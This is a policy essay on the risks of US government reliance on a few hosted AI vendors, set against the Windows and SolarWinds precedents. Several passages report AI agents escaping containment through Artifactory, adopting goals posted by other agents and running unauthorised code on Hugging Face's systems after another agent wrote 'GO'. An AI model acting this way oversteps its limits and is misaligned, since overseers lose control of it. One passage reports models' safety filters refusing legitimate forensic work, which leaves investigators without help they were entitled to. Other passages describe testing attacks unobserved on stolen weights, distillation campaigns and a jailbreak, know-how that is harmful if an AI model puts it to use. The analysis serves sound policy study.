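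Copies that the vendor can't update directly are another exception. An agency that runs published weights on its own machines has to replace them itself, and a model on an isolated classified network would probably need a separate update. This separation protects these agencies from a bad change at the vendor but also slows repairs.

### Stolen weights

Windows is a better precedent than SolarWinds for the theft of a model's weights. Anyone could buy a copy of Windows, examine it on a private machine and try attacks until one worked, without Microsoft seeing. Attacks on a hosted model pass through the vendor's computers, so the vendor may notice them and close the account. A thief who has the weights can experiment unobserved, study the model's internal activity, which customers cannot see, and run the model without the vendor's filters.

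An agency would see no sign of the theft, because its model would give the same answers as before and no update or unusual traffic would appear on its network. The vendor might notice that someone had copied a very large file. If it didn't, the first sign could be an attack that worked on the first attempt. Geer feared the same about secret flaws in Windows.

The thief would still have to carry out the attack through the normal service, where the vendor's filters might stop it. The stolen copy would also go out of date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's government customers moved through several versions within months, whereas many offices kept the same version of Windows for years. But if the vendor develops a successor from the stolen model, it may inherit some of that model's weaknesses, as fine-tuned models do. Anyone can study published weights, including Meta's, in private from the day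 of release.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research prototype after the Hugging Face incident and tightened access to others. In April, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's environment, according to a company statement quoted in Imbryk Gazette's *The Sovereign* (2026). Using a model without permission is less serious than having its weights, because the company can still monitor and stop that use.

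Instead of stealing a model's weights, attackers can train an imitation on its answers, a method called distillation, and experiment on that. The imitation would not be exact, but tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same teacher become vulnerable to more of the same attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns that used networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the amount of data these campaigns collected by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic could measure this because the answers came from its own servers, but it would have no similar way to measure what a thief did with stolen weights.

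### When the service stops

An outage is the easiest of the three events to notice, and it leaves the model unchanged. The harm depends on how much work agencies can do without the model. An attacker could cause an outage, and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes a warning that skilled intruders might suddenly shut down an AI company's operations. But the federal government caused the clearest examples from 2026.

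After President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's technology, the Treasury, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management were among the agencies that told FedScoop they had stopped using it or planned to. The government had allowed six months to remove the tools, but a growing number of agencies dropped them immediately, and some replaced them with other companies' products. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), the government also pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June; neither case involved an intruder.

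Tampering could also lead to an outage. In December 2020 CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion by noon the next day. If CISA gave a similar order about a hosted model, everyone who relied on that model would lose it within a day. Orion ran on a few servers in each agency, whereas GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week of September 2026.

A model can also become unavailable for one job. When Hugging Face began to investigate the July break-in, it gave frontier models the records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights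 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

It now advises others to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an incident. Running the model there would also keep stolen credentials and other evidence from leaving the organisation. A federal agency might not want to use a Chinese model for this work, so it would need to choose and test an alternative in advance.

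A second company's model is more useful as a backup during an outage than as a check on accuracy. Even if the two models make many of the same mistakes, one can replace the other as long as they don't depend on the same cloud or gateway.

### One target to guard, or many alike

Geer divided national risks into cascades and attacks on unique targets, and a hosted model is mostly the second kind. Thousands of government offices may use it, but an intruder would have to reach only a few places at the vendor or its cloud provider to alter it. Geer was fairly optimistic about unique targets because their operators know about them in advance.

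The AI companies are well known. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), a senior administration official told the *Washington Post* after the Cathedral report that Anthropic controlled something close to nuclear weapons material. Nobody had described SolarWinds' build system that way before 2020.

A vendor also depends on its own suppliers. LiteLLM's problem began with a security scanner, and Cathedral entered Anthropic through business software. OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory, another company's program for storing and distributing software packages. An inventory of national assets that listed only the AI companies would have missed all three products. Backups, Geer's usual remedy, are also of limited use here. A spare data centre helps in an outage, but it gives the same harmful answers if it runs the same altered weights.

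Cascades are less likely, because one agency's conversation with a model does not normally affect another's, but this could change if agents share tools. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared server to exchange discoveries, and some adopted goals that other agents had posted. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" on the message board.

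This was not a worm, because the agents did not infect one another through a common flaw, and some refused to take part even though they ran on the same model as others that did. They also had fewer safeguards than a commercial product. But harmful text might spread in a similar way among the hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil if many of them could read and write the same files. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials warned that agencies' own use of AI could open paths into government networks, as could old systems and contractors. Agencies can limit this risk without the vendor's help, because they decide which files and tools their agents share.

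## Whether agencies can diversify or switch suppliers

Geer and colleagues wanted no single operating system to run on more than half of a government's computers. The US government never tried this, and over the next two decades it came to depend on Microsoft for much more than desktops. When it began buying AI, by contrast, four companies offered it similar products within two months in 2025. In 2026 it shut one of the four, Anthropic, out of the Pentagon, which gives some evidence of how hard it is to change suppliers.

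### Dependence on Microsoft after 2003

The government paid for research on the 2003 warning but did not act on it when buying software. Geer recalled that the National Science Foundation almost immediately gave Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University and Stephanie Forrest $750,000 to study monocultures. Forrest had proposed randomising programs in 1997. Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security equipped its offices with Microsoft desktops, and by 2007 the Air Force was standardising its own desktops.

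Geer thought large companies stayed with Windows only to get full value from what they had already spent on it. He thought this also constrained Microsoft, because it could fix its security problems thoroughly only by dropping compatibility with old software, and customers who then had to start over might choose another supplier.

By 2021 the dependence extended to office software and e-mail. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) cited a study by the consulting firm Omdia that put Microsoft's share of the federal market at 85% for office productivity software and 60% for e-mail and calendars. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, accepted that most companies can tolerate a monoculture because it saves them money on training, maintenance and upgrades, but he thought the systems that support national defence were different. He wanted agencies, especially the Pentagon, to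 buy collaboration software from at least two providers, even if that was somewhat less efficient.

Rosenzweig called Omdia independent but did not say who had paid for its study, which matters because Microsoft's rivals stood to gain from his advice. He did disclose that his consulting firm had past and present clients with an interest in how organisations choose their technology. The market shares could still be accurate. They include one exception, file storage, where Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had roughly equal shares of the federal market. Agencies may have stayed diverse there because files are fairly easy to move between services, whereas a department's e-mail system connects to its log-ins, calendars and records.

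On 11 April 2024 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, ran an exercise to see how a monoculture changes what attackers try and achieve. One team played hackers backed by the Chinese government, and another defended two fictional agencies, one closer to a monoculture than the other.

A single exercise with invented agencies can't show how large the difference would be in real ones. A different group of attackers might have done better or worse against either agency for reasons unrelated to monoculture. The Center also found that people in the industry had no agreed way to measure monoculture and mostly relied on recognizing it when they saw it. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff reported that the exercise raised many questions it was not designed to answer. They asked NIST to define the risk and find a way to measure it, the White House to have agencies look for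 monocultures in their own systems, and Congress to investigate, but they did not advise agencies to diversify.

### The free upgrade after SolarWinds

The SolarWinds compromise led agencies to buy more from Microsoft. The Biden administration asked large technology companies to help it strengthen its defences, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised $150 million in technical services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the company also offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Under the heading that there is no such thing as a free lunch, it uses the episode to warn agencies about today's AI offers.

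ProPublica had investigated the offer in 2024 and reported that the upgrade was free only for a limited period, after which agencies that had installed it had to either pay for it or go through a costly change of supplier. Microsoft said its only aim had been to answer an urgent government request while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. Both accounts can be true, because agencies did need better security in 2021, and the offer could meet that need while also making Microsoft harder to replace.

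### Three later failures

Three failures between 2021 and 2024 involved software that many agencies share. A second supplier would have helped in all three, but much more in some than in others.

In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it linked to China was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, e-mail software that organisations run on their own machines. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that attackers had broken into at least 30,000 American organisations. Microsoft's hosted e-mail service did not have the flaws, so a customer could have avoided the attack by moving to that service, without changing suppliers.

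Two years later, hackers linked to China got into the hosted service. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign log-in tokens, and they forged tokens with it. The SVR had also forged tokens in 2020, using keys it stole from individual organisations, but this key worked for many of Microsoft's customers. The hackers read mail at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

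The Cyber Safety Review Board never reviewed SolarWinds, but it did investigate this theft. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, had made a series of avoidable errors and had an inadequate security culture. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and still didn't know how the hackers had got it. The State Department discovered the theft partly because it paid for more detailed logs than the standard licence provided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

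A faulty update, not an attack, caused the outage of 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike had sent customers the update for a program that runs deep inside Windows, and the computers that received it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and emergency services.

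| Failure | What customers shared | Scale | What a second supplier would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Server, 2021 | E-mail software on their own machines | At least 30,000 US organisations | Protected the offices that used it |
| Microsoft's hosted e-mail, 2023 | The vendor's signing key | 22 organisations | Protected the offices that used it, unless the hackers also broke into that supplier |
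| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One security program and its updates | 8.5 million computers | Kept part of each organisation working |

Of the three, the CrowdStrike outage is the best argument for diversity because, as Cowan had noted, accidents seldom hit two different systems at once. Macs and Linux machines kept working that day, and so did Windows machines with another company's security software. But CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage without any diversity by testing the update on a small group of customers first.

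Diversity offers less protection against the theft of e-mail. If half the departments had used another company's service, the hackers could still have read the other half's e-mail, and they might have chosen to attack whichever supplier was weaker.

### AI at a dollar an agency

The first government-wide AI agreements cost less than Microsoft's upgrade did after its free period. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) lists first-year prices of $1 per agency for OpenAI, $1 for Anthropic and $0.47 for Google. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes Anthropic's offer as $1 per user, which would still be very little for a large department.

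Most of those prices are no longer available. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was replacing its flat fee with charges based on use. Anthropic did the same in October, with a 40% discount on the tokens used by an agency's requests and the answers. Google's $0.47 offer expired on 15 November, and the company extended its agreement for a second time, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

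The change can be expensive even with a large discount. If a department has 50,000 employees who each use $10 of tokens a month at the normal price, a 40% discount brings its bill to $6 per employee per month, or $3.6 million a year, for something that may have cost it one dollar the year before. The bill is also hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner as saying that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens, and a Forrester analyst as saying that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

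This looks much like what Microsoft did when it gave something away, waited until people relied on it and then charged for it. Wilkinson writes that agencies were already struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. But the AI offers differ in two ways that make leaving easier. Several companies made them at the same time, so on Token Runner's figures an agency could have tried all three products for $2.47. And Anthropic's new agreement has no minimum purchase, so an agency that moves half its work to another model immediately pays Anthropic about half as much. If the agency had instead bought a licence for each employee, it would usually have to keep paying until the licences ran out.

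Charging by use therefore removes one cost of having a second supplier, but the agency still has to pay to review the other product's security, connect it to agency files, train staff and test it on real work. Those costs are much the same whether employees send the second model a thousand requests a month or a million, so a little-used backup is expensive per request.

### What the new contract clause does for an agency that leaves

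GSA has tried to reduce lock-in through its contracts. A new clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, covers chatbots, AI agents and other products that have a language model as an important feature and handle government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use those terms to cancel the government's rights. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal rules and plans a formal rulemaking later.

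An early draft of GSA's contract clause would have required vendors to give agencies access to both the old and new models before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days if the change was a major version and 15 if it was minor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said this was meant to prevent vendor lock-in. In June, GSA weakened the requirement to "reasonable efforts", which another firm, PilieroMazza, considered far less burdensome for contractors. Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause keeps the weaker wording, and therefore advises buyers not to count on the overlap.

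The overlap helps an agency move to the same vendor's next model, but an agency that wants to move to a competitor has to arrange and pay for its own period with both products. The clause is more useful for testing. Zava explains that the government may run its own automated tests on the product as its employees actually use it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means. An agency that has written a good set of tests for one model can run them on any other.

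Many agencies buy a model through an intermediary, which cannot decide when the developer will retire it. The intermediary only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire the model on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI planned to shut down its model evaluation tool on 30 November too, so a customer who used that tool to compare replacements would also have had to replace the tool.

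According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft would have required contractors to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats through documented interfaces, without technical barriers that made the data hard to move elsewhere. Zava's account of the final clause does not cover export. When a contract ends, according to Zava, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and search indexes, unless the government tells it otherwise in writing.

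Deletion protects secrets but also destroys some of what an agency would like to keep. An agency that has fine-tuned a model on years of benefit claims can take the claims to a new supplier and fine-tune another model on them. It can't usefully take the fine-tuned model, because the vendor is very unlikely to hand over a frontier model's weights, and the small adjustments made by fine-tuning are useless without them. The agency has to pay for the training again and find out what the new model does differently.

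The clause also requires the contractor to pay for removing its product if the government ends the contract because the contractor broke its terms, but caps the payment at 25% of the order's value, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On a $4 million order with $3 million of removal costs, the contractor would pay $1 million and the agency $2 million. At the old price of $1 per agency, the contractor would have paid at most 25 cents. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, but this is useful only if its employees have something else to use.

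Models with published weights offer the surest way to avoid lock-in, since an agency can keep its copy whatever the developer does. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 230 companies made this point in a letter in July. Some signatories stand to gain, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, but OpenAI and Google also signed. In the final clause, GSA relaxed its foreign-control requirements for models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Most developers who publish weights don't publish the rest, so their models don't qualify.

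Stronger exit rights might also leave agencies with fewer suppliers to choose from. While GSA was drafting the clause, some companies warned that they might have to look for government work outside its contracts, and Palantir asked the agency to drop it. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still saw several terms in the final version that could keep technology companies out of the public sector. These warnings are negotiating positions as well as predictions, and so far the largest AI companies have continued to sign agreements.

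### The removal of Anthropic as a test of switching

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led the government to drop an AI supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". When they failed to agree, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of sensitive systems.

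Some civilian agencies dropped Anthropic's products well before the six-month deadline and switched to other companies' tools. They could do this partly because they had been buying from several AI companies since the previous summer. Most had also used Claude under the government-wide agreement for little more than half a year, mainly for tasks that another chatbot can do, such as drafting text and writing code.

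The military had more to replace. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. A replacement there needs its own security approval, and the vendor's engineers cannot simply log in. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies in May, but that does not mean their products have already replaced Claude there. In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute. Anthropic had released that model after the original order, so at least one part of the Pentagon had kept using the company's newest products for months.

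Neither the White House nor the Pentagon appears to have published what the removal cost. The licences were cheap, so most of the cost was probably staff time spent finding where Claude was used, rebuilding tools and checking the results. Even a rough record of the hours each agency spent would be more useful for planning the next switch than the price of any contract.

Switching would also take more work today, because employees have built many agents on GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon had to move 200,000 of them to another model, and each took an hour to adjust and test, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. Many of those agents are probably trivial or abandoned, and another AI model could do some of the testing, but someone would first have to work out which agents mattered.

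The ban did not last everywhere. By October, GSA had signed the new agreement that offers Claude to civilian agencies at a discount. Wilkinson describes Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave it a contract without competition. An agency that removed Claude in March and wanted it back in the autumn had to pay to switch twice. This risk hardly came up in the debate over Windows, when nobody expected the government to ban Microsoft.

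### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had used one of them to retaliate unconstitutionally against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

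The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The technical premise is sound, since a vendor that disagreed with a military operation could in principle make its model less helpful. The vendor already has the kind of access that the SVR stole to alter Orion.

But every company that sells the government a hosted model has this ability, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the ability alone cannot explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors. The government also needs a reason to think Anthropic is more likely to misuse its position. Its reason was that Anthropic had openly asked for limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic can fairly reply that a supplier planning to sabotage its customer would be unlikely to state its objections during contract negotiations first. The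 government can respond that it should not have to rely on the goodwill of a company that has already refused some of its terms.

If the concern is the vendor's influence, replacing Claude with Gemini or ChatGPT only changes which company the Pentagon has to trust. The Pentagon could reduce that influence by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines and testing each new version before accepting it. It would then get fixes later and still depend on how the developer had trained the model.

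### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Another dispute with the government in 2026, separate from the Pentagon's ban, cut off all of Anthropic's customers at once from two models. Dunham (2026) calls this the Anthropic suspension in *The case for keeping your AI options open*.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got it to ignore its safeguards. The administration had already asked Anthropic to delay the models, without success. The administration wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

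Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The jailbreak let people use the models to look for flaws in software. Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem shared by competing models such as GPT-5.5, and that it did not justify taking a commercial product away from customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The government relented after nearly three weeks, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

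An agency that began a careful 30-day evaluation of a replacement on the day of the order would have got the original models back before finishing. In an interruption that short, a backup is useful only if the agency has already tested it. The order covered only two models, so customers could also switch to one of Anthropic's older models, which they probably knew better than a competitor's. A customer can therefore prepare for some interruptions without a second supplier.

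Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the AI company Cohere, told a conference in September that an organisation should control the "off switch" for its AI. Cohere sells models that customers can run themselves, so the suspension was good publicity for it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research group, told Axios that he expected people to conclude that the government might also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). If the government restricted several companies' models at once for the same reason, a second American supplier would be little help.

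### A 50% cap with four suppliers

The cap Geer and colleagues proposed would be easier to meet with AI than with operating systems in 2003, when moving from Windows to Linux meant giving up Microsoft Office. Four companies now sell the government general-purpose models that take ordinary text and can do most of the same office work. With equal shares, each would have 25%, far below the cap.

Deciding what the cap should count is harder. Geer and his co-authors could count computers. An agency could count employees with access to a model, requests, tokens or AI agents, and each measure would give different shares. If every employee has access to all three models on GenAI.mil but nearly everyone uses Gemini, each model has a third of the access but Gemini does nearly all the work. When Gemini was its only model, the portal would have exceeded a cap by any of these measures. The shares can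 also change within weeks as users move to the newest model. Competing models may also run on the same cloud, and a cap on models would not limit dependence on that cloud.

With so few suppliers, the loss of one can push another over the cap. Suppose four companies have 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% of the government's AI work, which satisfies the cap. If the government bans the largest and its work goes to the others in proportion to their shares, the second company's share rises to 64% (35 of the remaining 55 points). To get back under the cap, the government would have to steer work to two companies that most of its employees had not chosen, perhaps because their models were worse at it.

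The remaining suppliers would also need enough spare computing power. The table shows how much extra work each would take on if one of several equal suppliers disappeared.

| Equal suppliers | Share of each | Extra work for each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |

If a government just met the cap, with two suppliers at 50% each, and one failed, the other would need to double its service to the government immediately. A large AI company could probably do this on its ordinary cloud, because the government is one of many customers. It would be much harder on a classified network, where the hardware is fixed and new machines need approval. If a fault or an order also cut off the failed supplier's private customers, they would compete with the government for the same spare capacity. An agency could reserve capacity in advance, but it would pay for that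 even in years when nothing went wrong.

Charney's old objection to forced diversity also applies to a cap, which could make some offices use a model that does their work worse. Each extra supplier gives attackers another company to break into. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a cap would protect a government better against losing a supplier than against bad answers.

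GSA is in a better position to cap each company's share of the government's work than anyone was in 2003, because it negotiates for the whole government and could see from its bills how much work each company does. But a cap would not show whether a particular office could keep working without its usual model. GSA could find that out more directly by having an office switch to its backup for a day.
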